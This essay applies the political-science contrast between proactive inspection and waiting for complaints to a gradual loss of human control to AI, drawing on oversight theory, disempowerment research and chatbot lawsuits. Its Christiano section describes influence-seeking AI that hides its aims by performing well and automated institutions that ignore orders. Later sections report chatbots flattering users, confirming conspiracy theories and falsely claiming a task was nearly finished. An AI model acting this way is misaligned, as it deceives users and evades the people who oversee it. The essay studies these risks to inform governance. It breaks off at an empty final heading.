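# Proactive monitoring or waiting for complaints: how governments could detect a gradual loss of control to AI

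## Two ways to oversee, and what gradual loss of control to AI means

Police-patrol oversight and fire-alarm oversight are two ways of checking on people or organisations that act on someone else's behalf. A police-patrol overseer goes looking for problems, while a fire-alarm overseer waits for the people affected to complain. Political scientists drew the distinction in the 1980s to describe how the US Congress oversees federal agencies. It also bears on the newer question of how a government would notice if people were slowly losing their influence over institutions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

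### The problem of delegation

A patient goes to a doctor because the doctor knows more about medicine, but that also makes the doctor's work hard for the patient to judge. Political scientists call the patient the principal and the doctor the agent. McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?* distinguishes agency costs from agency losses. Agency costs are what the principal spends on hiring, managing and watching the agent. Agency losses are the harm that follows when the agent makes choices that are worse from the principal's point of view. A principal who spends more money and time watching the agent may lose less to bad choices.

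McCubbins holds that losses occur when three conditions are met at once: the agent can act without asking first, so the principal can only respond afterwards; the agent and the principal want different things; and the principal has no effective check on the agent. The check is usually missing because people who hire an expert for knowledge they lack cannot easily judge the expert's work. Agents also delegate, as a doctor does when sending a patient to a specialist, and each handover puts the principal one step further from the work.

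Scholars disagree about how much damage this does. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One expects expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, and concludes that delegating power amounts to abdicating it. The other points to the large amount of oversight that legislators carry out and assumes that it is enough. By McCubbins's fairly modest standard, oversight succeeds if legislators have enough information to infer, with some accuracy, whether an agency is serving their interests. They don't need to master the technical details of its work, but they do have to judge whether the information they receive is accurate, which is the hard part.

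### Patrols, alarms and the tools in between

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named two forms of oversight, police-patrol and fire-alarm, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) reproduces its definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" on its own initiative. It does this to find and remedy violations of its goals, and also to deter them, since an agency that expects inspection has a reason to comply. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress inspects much less. It sets up "a system of rules, procedures, and informal practices" through which citizens and interest groups can examine agency decisions, accuse an agency of violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. For this to work, someone has to give people access to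 information, a right to object and an authority that will respond.

For example, a health inspector who visits a restaurant kitchen unannounced is on patrol, while a phone line for diners who fall ill after a meal is a fire alarm.

For Congress, the Congressional Research Service gives annual budget hearings as an example of patrol. Its example of a fire alarm is the scandal of 2014 over long waits for care at some veterans' hospitals, where patients had died while on waiting lists. News outlets exposed the delays, and members of Congress then investigated and passed legislation. The department's own inspector general had reported on the problem as well, though, and an inspector general has a standing mandate to look for waste and abuse. Even a textbook alarm had some patrol in it. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) likewise describes Congress as engaging in both kinds, although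 legislators tend to prefer complaints because patrols take more of their time and win them less credit. (Writers on AI also use "fire alarm" for a signal that very advanced AI is near, which is a different meaning.)

Most practical tools fall somewhere between the two forms, depending on who decides that a check should happen and who produces the information.

| Tool | Who starts it | Who produces the information | Position on the line |
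|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | The overseer | The overseer's inspectors | Patrol |
| Routine statistics | The overseer, on a schedule | A statistical office, from surveys and records | Close to patrol |
| Compelled report | The overseer, by law | The company or agency under oversight | Middle |
| Whistleblowing | An insider | The insider | Close to alarm |
| Lawsuit | Someone who claims harm | The parties to the case | Alarm |

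A compelled report is information that the law requires a company or agency to send to the government. It resembles a patrol because the overseer demands it without waiting for a complaint, but it also resembles an alarm because the overseer learns only what someone else, in this case the overseen party, chooses to write down. The Congressional Research Service notes that some reports to Congress are due every year or half-year, while a specific event triggers others. A yearly report is more like a patrol, and an event-triggered report is more like an alarm, with the weakness that the overseen party decides whether the event has happened. If the overseer sends auditors to check the reports, the oversight becomes more like a patrol.

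### What it means to lose control gradually

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, enough disruption can cause people to lose control even if no AI system gains it. Control also comes in degrees, and a group can keep it over one matter while losing it over another. The paper describes the pursuit of a goal as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Patrols and alarms both belong to the sensing step, where distorted or late signals can break the loop.

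A second distinction, between active and passive loss of control, comes from an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors do the same or because they trust the results, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Passive loss of control is the delegation problem on a very large scale, with an agent whose work the principal can no longer evaluate.

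Gradual loss of control is a slow decline in people's ability to steer institutions and AI systems, with no single event marking it. It would happen mainly by the passive route, though active misbehaviour could speed it up. Two accounts of how it might happen have shaped most of the discussion.

### Christiano's two-part picture

In the earlier account, *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted the stereotype of a malicious AI system that takes its creators by surprise, and described two other ways things could go wrong.

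The first begins with measurement. Machine learning finds strategies by trial and error, which works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It can discover which messages will get Bob to vote for Alice much more easily than it can help Bob work out whether a vote for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. People therefore give AI systems proxies, such as profit in place of value to customers, or reported crime in place of actual crime. For a while, people notice when a proxy differs from the real goal and fix it. As the systems grow more complex, the fixes become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people leave those to trial and error too.

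Christiano gives the example of law enforcement that optimises for fewer complaints and a stronger public sense of security, and may end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. An overseer who counted complaints would see an improvement. Christiano also thinks there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, informed observers would disagree in good faith, and in the short term the shift would look much like corporate lobbying or ordinary principal-agent problems.

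In the second part, some AI systems come to seek influence. Training tries out a vast number of internal strategies and keeps the ones that perform well. A system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well because doing so gains it a wider role, so good performance does not distinguish it from a system that simply does its job. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems, but found it "very plausible" that it would happen by default. Early on, these systems would make themselves useful and look harmless. There would be occasional small failures, and if people fixed those well, they might never get a medium-sized warning. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could set off so many failures at once that people could not recover.

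Christiano called the first ending a whimper and the second a bang. The bang also builds up slowly, and Christiano allowed that it could be bloodless, with leaders one day giving an order and finding that their automated institutions ignore it. In a later interview, on the podcast AXRP in 2021, he compared the AI workforce to 100 billion employees. After people have delegated that much work, he said, they will eventually be unable to take it back, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" will be an AI system that does not want them to.

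### The six claims of Kulveit and co-authors

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues in six steps that steady improvement in AI is enough to cause a gradual loss of control, even if no AI seeks influence, because businesses, governments and cultural institutions replace people wherever a machine is the more competitive choice.

1. People live within large systems, such as economies and states, which respond to human action and shape the collective future. These systems broadly serve human preferences today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
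2. Two kinds of control keep them in line. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from the fact that the systems need human labour and thought in order to run.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the results might drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people do.
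5. The systems depend on one another. Economic power can buy influence over regulation, for instance, and favourable regulation can bring more economic power, so drift in one system can worsen drift in another.
6. If several systems drift together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme they could not even secure their own survival, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe.

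The argument depends mostly on the second claim, about implicit control, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Governments need soldiers to fight and workers to pay tax. Because soldiers can refuse orders and workers can strike, rulers have a reason to respect votes they would prefer to ignore. A state with an automated army and a tax base of AI companies could still hold elections, but its rulers would have much less reason to respect the results. Most people pay for what they buy out of wages, so losing work would also reduce their influence on the economy as consumers. In culture, human taste would have less influence on which ideas spread as AI systems produced more of what people read and watch.

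Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence falls, though their living standards may hold steady or even rise. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer meet their own needs. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice, which is partly why Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics of human influence.

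Their argument also makes the 1984 model harder to apply. McCubbins and Schwartz could treat Congress as an overseer outside the agencies it oversaw. In gradual disempowerment, the state is one of the systems that may drift out of human control, so the government doing the monitoring would also need to be monitored.

### How firm the forecast is

Both accounts are forecasts, not established facts. Kulveit and colleagues phrase their central claims with "could" and "might", and they published the conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), as a position paper, which argues for a view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as uncertain.

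In the most systematic review of the evidence, Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication in AI systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious gaps in validity, not that the risk is unlikely. The review covered only the active route, not the passive and delegated ones, so its verdict is not evidence for or against the gradual account.

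Research on everyday AI use comes somewhat closer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. This finding concerns individual skill and is only limited evidence about who controls a hospital or a health ministry. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, distinguishes the disempowerment of individual users from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues forecast, but suggests a link between them. People working with AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, and if the assistants distort the values behind that work, important output could drift from what people want well before autonomous systems compete with them directly.

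*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a more basic objection to gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues. In these scenarios, Jedlička argues, every feedback loop makes the decline worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička instead expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. The history of technology gives this some support, although Jedlička uses the historical cases as guides to thinking and draws no probabilities from them. Christiano did expect resistance, but thought that populist reform movements would be poorly aimed and that states which slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether opposition would come early enough and find the right target, and fire-alarm oversight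 depends on this too. If Jedlička is right, governments should hear many complaints about AI, some of which may be about the loss of influence itself.

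## The case for relying on complaints

If people do object to losing influence, a government may be able to rely on them to report the loss and put its own effort into answering their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz made the general case for this approach in 1984. They argued that Congress carried out few inspections because it had sensibly chosen to rely on complaints, not because it was neglecting its duty, as other scholars had concluded.

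### What complaints do better than inspection

Most of what an agency does breaks no rule and hurts nobody, or hurts people too little for them to object. Inspectors on patrol spend time reviewing it anyway, and they miss most violations because they can check only a sample. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and 100 of them do harm. Inspectors who check 500 at random will find about five of the harmful ones, miss the other 95, and spend 99% of their time on decisions that hurt nobody. If one victim in five complains, the overseer hears of 20 harmful decisions without sending out any inspectors.

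Complaints uncover more harm than inspection only while a victim's chance of complaining is higher than the share of decisions that inspectors check, which is 5% in this example. Sorting true complaints from false ones also takes time.

Alarms also shift the work of oversight onto other people. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, list a patrol's tasks as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. With an alarm, interest groups do most of this work. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, add that close inspection defeats one of the main reasons for delegating, which is to gain from specialisation. Similarly, a hospital that adopted an AI system to save doctors' time would lose that benefit if it had doctors repeat all the system's work.

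People who live with a problem often know more about it than an inspector could find out. Raustiala (2004), in *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC*, studied the environmental agreement that Canada, Mexico and the United States negotiated alongside their free trade deal. Any resident or private group in the three countries can allege that one of the governments is failing to enforce its own environmental law. People living beside the continent's rivers and factories can watch them all, which a small secretariat could never do. Raustiala judged this arrangement more effective than proactive monitoring alone and probably cheaper, and valued it for involving citizens in oversight.

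McCubbins and Schwartz also argued that complaints help when laws are vague. Legislators often write goals so loosely that an inspector could not tell whether an agency had violated them. A complaint identifies a specific decision that someone says harmed them, and the legislature can then decide whether that was what it meant to prevent. Laws on AI are often vague in this way. If a statute demands "meaningful human oversight" of automated decisions, an inspector may not know whether a caseworker who approves 200 AI recommendations a day is providing it. If a family lost its housing benefit through one of those approvals and complained, someone would have to answer that question.

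The prospect of complaints can also change behaviour before anyone complains. In a mathematical model of lobbying, Epstein and O'Halloran (1995) found that the threat of a complaint can be enough to win concessions, because agencies moderate their proposals in advance to gain the support of interest groups. AI companies that expect lawsuits have a similar reason to test their products. However, an overseer who receives no complaints may struggle to tell whether companies are behaving well or the complaint system isn't working.

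### When an overseer can believe a complaint

People who complain usually want something, so an overseer needs a reason to believe them. Lupia and McCubbins built a model of when a legislator can learn from someone who might be lying.

In the model, an agency proposes a policy to replace the existing one. Both policies are points on a line from 0 to 1. The legislator has a favourite point and wants whichever policy lies nearer to it, but does not know where the proposal lies. A better-informed outsider, who also has a favourite point, tells the legislator that the proposal is better than the existing policy, or that it is worse. With probability *v*, an independent source then reveals the truth, and an outsider who has lied incurs a penalty, *t*. The legislator can also pay to investigate directly. Finally, the legislator accepts the proposal or keeps the existing policy.

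An outsider considering a lie therefore faces an expected penalty of *t* × *v*. If the penalty is 0.4 and the chance of exposure is one in four, the expected penalty is 0.1. The outsider can gain at most the distance between the two policies by lying, so has no reason to lie when they are less than 0.1 apart. The legislator still cannot be certain that a complaint is true, but can rule out lies about differences that small.

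Lupia and McCubbins identify four conditions that help the legislator learn:

- the outsider would pay a penalty for lying;
- someone else may be able to verify the message;
- the outsider probably wants the same outcome as the legislator;
- an informed person has taken some visible and costly action.

Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient for the legislator to learn from a complaint. If all four are missing, the legislator learns nothing from it. If inspection is also too expensive, delegating power amounts to giving it up.

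In the version of the model that Lupia and McCubbins work through, the agency takes the costly action by putting its proposal forward. The legislator can infer that the change is large enough to be worth the trouble. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) describes the condition more broadly, as one reason any source of information may be credible. By that logic, a group that spends heavily on a complaint probably has a lot at stake.

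Bawn also raises the objection that the groups that complain about regulation are its winners and losers, so their views are usually more extreme than those of Congress or the agency. The damage is limited because legislators generally know where such groups stand and can discount their claims accordingly. Bawn notes that Congress is more likely to be unsure what the current air quality rules are achieving than what the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association wants from them. Lupia and McCubbins suggest using the conflict between rival groups, since each has a reason to be truthful if the others can damage its reputation by exposing a falsehood.

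Some distortions are harder to correct. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review research on complainants who have their own interests. Students complain to a professor about a grade that is too low but never about one that is too high. People who deal with a government office do the same, so mistakes in their favour stay hidden. This matters for AI because a system can weaken people's judgement while pleasing them, and users often approve of the conversations in which that happens. Other complainants object to everything, and an overseer who hears too many trivial alarms may start to ignore them all.

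### Channels for complaints about AI

Lawsuits meet the conditions of the 1994 model unusually well. Suing is expensive, courts punish perjury, and the company being sued has a strong incentive to expose false claims. A judge can also order the company to hand over internal documents. This gives the public some of the benefits of an inspection, while a private plaintiff starts the process and pays for most of it.

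A complaint to a consumer agency is easy to file, so a single one is weaker evidence. But many complaints from people who do not know each other help corroborate one another.

Journalists can expose wrongdoing that its victims do not know about. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica revealed a private Facebook group in which US Border Patrol agents had joked about the deaths of migrants. Migrants could not see the group, so they could hardly have complained about it. The story led to a congressional investigation, which *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) cites as an example of oversight that took years.

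The most valuable complainants about AI companies may be their employees, who see tests, internal messages and decisions that outsiders do not. But employees risk their careers by reporting what they see. In the 1994 model, this risk makes a whistleblower more believable, but it also keeps many people quiet. Legal protection against retaliation makes reports slightly less credible but more numerous, and a government can make up for the lost credibility by checking them.

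California tried to strengthen this channel with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the most capable AI models. The law forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers inside the company. The largest developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report internally. However, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

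The final law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out engineers and salespeople who come across a danger by chance, as well as the contractors and unpaid advisers whom an earlier draft included. Covered employees are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated this law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

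Gradual loss of control does not happen in a single incident, so an employee who realised that a government department could no longer function without the company's model, or check what the model did, would struggle to fit that concern into the definition. California also has a general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but handing decisions to an AI system is usually legal. Supporters of relying on complaints can fairly answer that a legislature could widen both the list of protected people and the list of reportable dangers. Doing so would probably cost less than building an inspectorate.

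### Whether there would be time to respond

A complaint usually comes after harm has begun. Relying on complaints therefore makes sense only if the harm spreads slowly enough for people to correct it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give reasons to expect that it will. They set out a position between those who think superintelligence will remake society and those who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence must follow.

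A court system, for instance, cannot hand sentencing to a model as soon as the model is good enough. It first has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and lawyers and defendants can object at each step. On this view, a government has many chances to hear that something is going wrong, and the early warnings come while people still hold most jobs and public offices.

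Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan described resilience as action taken before a harm occurs to limit the damage. They thought some measures would help however AI develops, including whistleblower protections, early warning systems and duties to report adverse events. The last two are closer to patrols, so their position supports strong alarms without ruling out other kinds of monitoring. They mainly argue against treating the worst forecasts as settled and restricting AI on that basis.

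Slow change gives people longer to object, but it also makes a loss of control harder to notice, because each year looks much like the one before. Kulveit and colleagues could accept almost all of this account of the pace of change and still expect people to lose control in the end.

### Chatbots and minors

Complaints have already changed how companies treat one AI harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to one of the service's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That August the parents of a 16-year-old brought a similar case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, over their son's conversations with ChatGPT.

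Authorities and companies then responded fairly quickly. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the harm to children. In October California passed a law that requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured people sue. By late November Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

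Complaints worked in these cases because the harm was visible and each case had a named child, a date and a family with a powerful reason to act. The chatbot service had stored the conversations, so the parents could show a court what the system had written. Advocacy lawyers were ready to take the cases, and judges are obliged to respond to a lawsuit, while legislators are not obliged to respond to a letter. The Federal Trade Commission's orders, which came after the first lawsuits, also suggest how regulators can use complaints to decide what to monitor.

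The success has limits. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death of Garcia's son. The complaint could come only after he died, and the ban on open-ended chats for minors followed about 21 months after his death. The lawsuits also do not show how many children were harmed in less visible ways, such as by coming to depend on a chatbot for decisions they would once have made themselves or talked over with a friend.

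### What a working alarm needs

For a complaint to correct a harm, five things have to happen in turn. The first four determine whether an overseer learns of the harm. If each of those four happens 80% of the time, independently of the others, the overseer learns of 41% of harms. If each happens 40% of the time, the overseer learns of less than 3%. The inspectors who checked one decision in twenty would find more than that, provided they recognised harm when they saw it.

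1. Someone notices the harm. A death or a wrongful arrest is hard to miss. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, warns of a slower effect: poorly understood systems become part of an institution's routine and gradually change the quality of its knowledge and the independence of its staff's judgement. People may see the change only once it is too entrenched to reverse easily.

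2. Someone traces the harm to its cause. A person whom an office refuses a loan may not know that a model recommended the refusal. The evidence also has to be easy to check. Cameron and Gordon find that voters often disregard an alarm they cannot verify almost for free, because the accused can dismiss it as fake, so they stress the importance of trusted journalism and fact-checking.

3. Reporting the harm is worth someone's effort. A parent who has lost a child will spend years on a lawsuit. If ten million people each lose a little influence over their local government, the total loss may be far larger, yet none of them has much reason to spend even an afternoon on it. Organised groups can sometimes pool such small grievances, if they have the money and a legal right to bring the case.

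4. An authority receives the complaint and treats it as its own responsibility. A complaint about AI might belong to a consumer agency, a privacy regulator or an attorney general. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models several overseers who share a task and finds that each may leave the work to the others, even when they all want the same result. Better tools for oversight can make this worse, because each overseer then gains more from what the others discover.

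5. The authority acts. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists know much less about why individual legislators decide to intervene than about the procedures that allow them to. Under the North American environmental agreement, even a successful complaint leads only to a published record of the facts, and the environment ministers of the three governments, including the accused one, first vote on whether to prepare it. By 2004, as Raustiala reports, 43 complaints had produced nine such records. A firmer response can change behaviour: Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do, even though Congress is not well designed for oversight.

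## The case for looking before anyone complains

A complaint corrects a harm only if people notice it, trace its cause, bother to report it and reach an authority that acts. Supporters of police-patrol oversight argue that a gradual loss of control would make every one of those steps less likely, and that the complaints that did get through might come too late. Their argument has five premises:

1. The harm spreads thinly across many people and builds up over time.
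2. People are often content with each act of delegation.
3. No organised group has a large enough stake to complain on everyone's behalf.
4. The channels for complaint weaken as AI systems come to handle them and as institutions need people less.
5. Reversing the change gets harder with time.

If all five claims hold, a government that waits for complaints will learn too little about the problem, and too late, so someone has to look for it before anyone complains. The argument depends heavily on the claim about reversal, because a society that could take its decisions back from AI systems at any time could safely wait for people to object, however long that took.

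### Small losses that add up

Suppose a city council lets an AI system choose which potholes to fill, then where to put bus stops, then which planning objections deserve a hearing. Each resident loses a little influence at each step, and the potholes probably get filled faster. After ten such steps, the council still holds its public meetings but decides very little at them, and no resident could say when that happened.

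The same thing can happen to one person. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models someone who takes advice from an AI system and is always free to ignore it. Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round of advice, the share becomes

(1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one round, 37% after five and 54% after ten, and eventually levels off at 67%. An inspector who checked only after the first round would find 10% and might reasonably approve the system.

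Oberman also asks when an adviser rewarded for the user's approval does best by deliberately building up reliance. In one worked example, this is never the best strategy in sessions of fifteen rounds but is in sessions of sixteen, and a single check before release could not distinguish the two cases. Oberman calls the equation a caricature, so it shows how reliance could build up but is not evidence of how fast it does. If the mechanism is roughly right, though, proactive monitoring would have to be repeated after release.

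Growing wealth could also hide the losses. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century. If AI doubled output while labour's share fell to 40%, total pay would still rise by a third. Most workers would be paid more even though workers as a group had lost much of their economic weight.

A supporter of waiting for complaints can object that a harm may be small on average but severe for a few people. An AI system that takes over a benefits office will at some point wrongly cut off a family, and that family's complaint could alert everyone to the wider change, much as a few bereaved parents drew attention to chatbots' effects on children.

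A complaint can sometimes expose a wider loss of control, but the authority handling it usually settles only the case in front of it. If an AI system wrongly stops a family's payments, for example, the authority restores them and has the supplier fix the fault. The office using the system then has a more accurate tool and a better reason to let it make more decisions. Complaints are good at catching bad decisions, but a gradual loss of control could happen mostly through good ones, which nobody has grounds to appeal.

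### Content with each handover

People usually delegate because they benefit from it. The largest study of how they feel afterwards is *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors published in January 2026. Sharma and one co-author worked at Anthropic, the maker of the AI assistant Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models instead of people to read them. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or hand over decisions that depend on their own values. In a test against human raters, more than 95% of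 the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

The researchers call this risk "disempowerment potential" because they can rarely tell from a transcript what the user did next. In some conversations, however, users said they had sent a message Claude wrote for them, or had acted on a conspiracy theory Claude had confirmed. The researchers call these cases "actualized".

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* measures approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The table combines the paper's severe rates with these approval results. The baseline is the share of thumbs-up ratings across the whole rated sample.

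| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where the harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Severe cases are rare, but AI assistants hold many conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the first row alone would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Milder cases of each kind are far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

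The third column supports the premise. Users liked the conversations that put their judgement at risk more than they liked the average one. Claude had not pushed them into it, since they typically asked what to do or say and accepted the answer with little resistance.

In the last column, however, approval fell below the baseline in two of the three kinds of case where harm seemed to have occurred. Some users who sent messages Claude had written said they immediately regretted it and should have trusted their own intuition. People can evidently come to regret delegating once they see the result, and a complaint system could make use of that.

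There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. The researchers often recognised these cases because users expressed regret, so we would expect low ratings. And users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave approving ratings, presumably because they had not noticed anything wrong. People feel this regret only when they can see a bad result and connect it to the AI. Someone who sends a clumsy message to a former partner can see the result within an hour, but a town that has handed its planning decisions to a model may never see what its residents would have chosen.

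The study has other limits. It covers one company's assistant and examines conversations one at a time, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. It also concerns personal advice, so applying it to courts or ministries requires further inference. *Who's in Charge?* adds that deferring to an AI system is not disempowering in itself, any more than following a doctor's advice is.

A different objection is that people can enjoy each act of delegation and still dislike where it is leading. Some evidence supports this. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Most felt that AI had made them more capable, but most were also very sceptical about its effects on society, with worries ranging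 from loneliness and lost jobs to human extinction.

Yet they did not plan to use it any differently. One business owner's chatbot promised her a presentation for investors, assured her several times that it was nearly done, and failed ten hours before the meeting, but she went on using it. A German actor and care worker described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society and said that she could not stop it. Beacock and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, recruited only people who already used AI every day, so the study doesn't cover those who refuse to. But it suggests that people can worry seriously for a long time without ever complaining. Someone worried about society in general has no decision to overturn and no office to write to, so they probably would not complain, though they would tell an interviewer who asked.

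### Who would pay to complain

Even people who do object may leave it to others to complain. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If everyone in a group will share a benefit whether or not they helped win it, each member has a reason to let the others do the work. A large group can therefore fail to act in its own interest even when all its members agree what that interest is.

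A little arithmetic makes the point. Suppose that winning is worth *V* to a group of *n* people in equal shares, that one person's effort raises the chance of winning by *p*, and that the effort costs that person *c*. Someone who considers only their own gain will make the effort only if

*p* × *V* / *n* > *c*

If ten million people each value keeping a human decision-maker in some public service at $100, it is worth $1 billion to them together. But if a formal challenge costs $500 in time and fees, no individual will bring one, even if it is certain to succeed. A company that stands to earn $50 million from automating the service will spend $1 million on lobbying for it. AI suppliers are a small group with large individual stakes, and Olson concluded that such groups tend to organise better than large groups with small individual stakes.

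Some large groups do organise, such as trade unions and farm lobbies. Olson argued that they survive by offering something that only members get, such as insurance or professional services, or by making membership compulsory, and that they fund their political work from the proceeds. He also allowed for groups in which one member cares enough to bear the whole cost, as a rich foundation could today.

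Those exceptions partly support the objection. Judges, doctors, teachers and caseworkers would lose the most influence if AI took over their decisions, and they already have professional associations, paid staff and lawyers. Civil liberties groups also exist. So it is an exaggeration to say that no organised group would complain.

Such groups would complain about threats to their own interests, which only partly overlap with the public's. A doctors' association would defend doctors' jobs and standing, and might drop its objection to AI making decisions in return for better pay or protection from lawsuits. An overseer would also tend to discount its warnings as self-interested, often rightly. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that unions would lose much of their leverage once employers had AI systems that could do their members' jobs. The premise is therefore only partly right. Some groups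 would complain, but they would speak for the whole public only when its interests happened to match their own, and many of them would be losing strength as the problem grew.

### When complaints pass through AI

An agency that receives 10,000 complaints a month has good reason to let an AI system sort them, merge duplicates, draft replies and write a summary for the head of the agency. Suppose that 300 of the complainants say they could not find a human responsible for their case. If the system files complaints by subject, those 300 may be spread across twelve categories, such as housing and parking, with 25 in each. Groups that small would not make the list of the month's main problems, so the summary would omit the one kind of complaint that bears on human control, even though nobody had suppressed it.

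Institutions may also have less reason to listen to complaints once they no longer depend on people's labour and taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that AI might give the state more influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise against the state.

AI may well do the opposite, at least at first. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to read a refusal letter, find the rule that applies and draft an appeal in ten minutes. If AI cuts the cost of a challenge from $500 to $5, then by Olson's arithmetic a person with $100 at stake has reason to bring one when it raises their chance of winning by more than five percentage points. Advocacy groups could also use AI to search thousands of refusals for a pattern that no victim could see alone.

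An overseer can learn little about how much someone cares from a complaint that took ten minutes and no money to send. An agency that receives ten times as many letters will also need AI to read them, which brings back the problem of relying on AI summaries. But AI could also make it easier to check whether a complaint is true.

It isn't clear which effect will be larger. The channels for complaint may well be getting stronger today, so the premise that they will weaken is the most speculative of the five. It is a forecast about a later stage, when institutions depend much less on people. It also creates a problem for proactive monitoring, because a government that no longer needed its citizens would have as little reason to send out inspectors as to answer complaints. If the forecast is right, it mainly supports setting up monitoring early, while governments still depend on people who can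 insist on it.

### Why a late complaint may be useless

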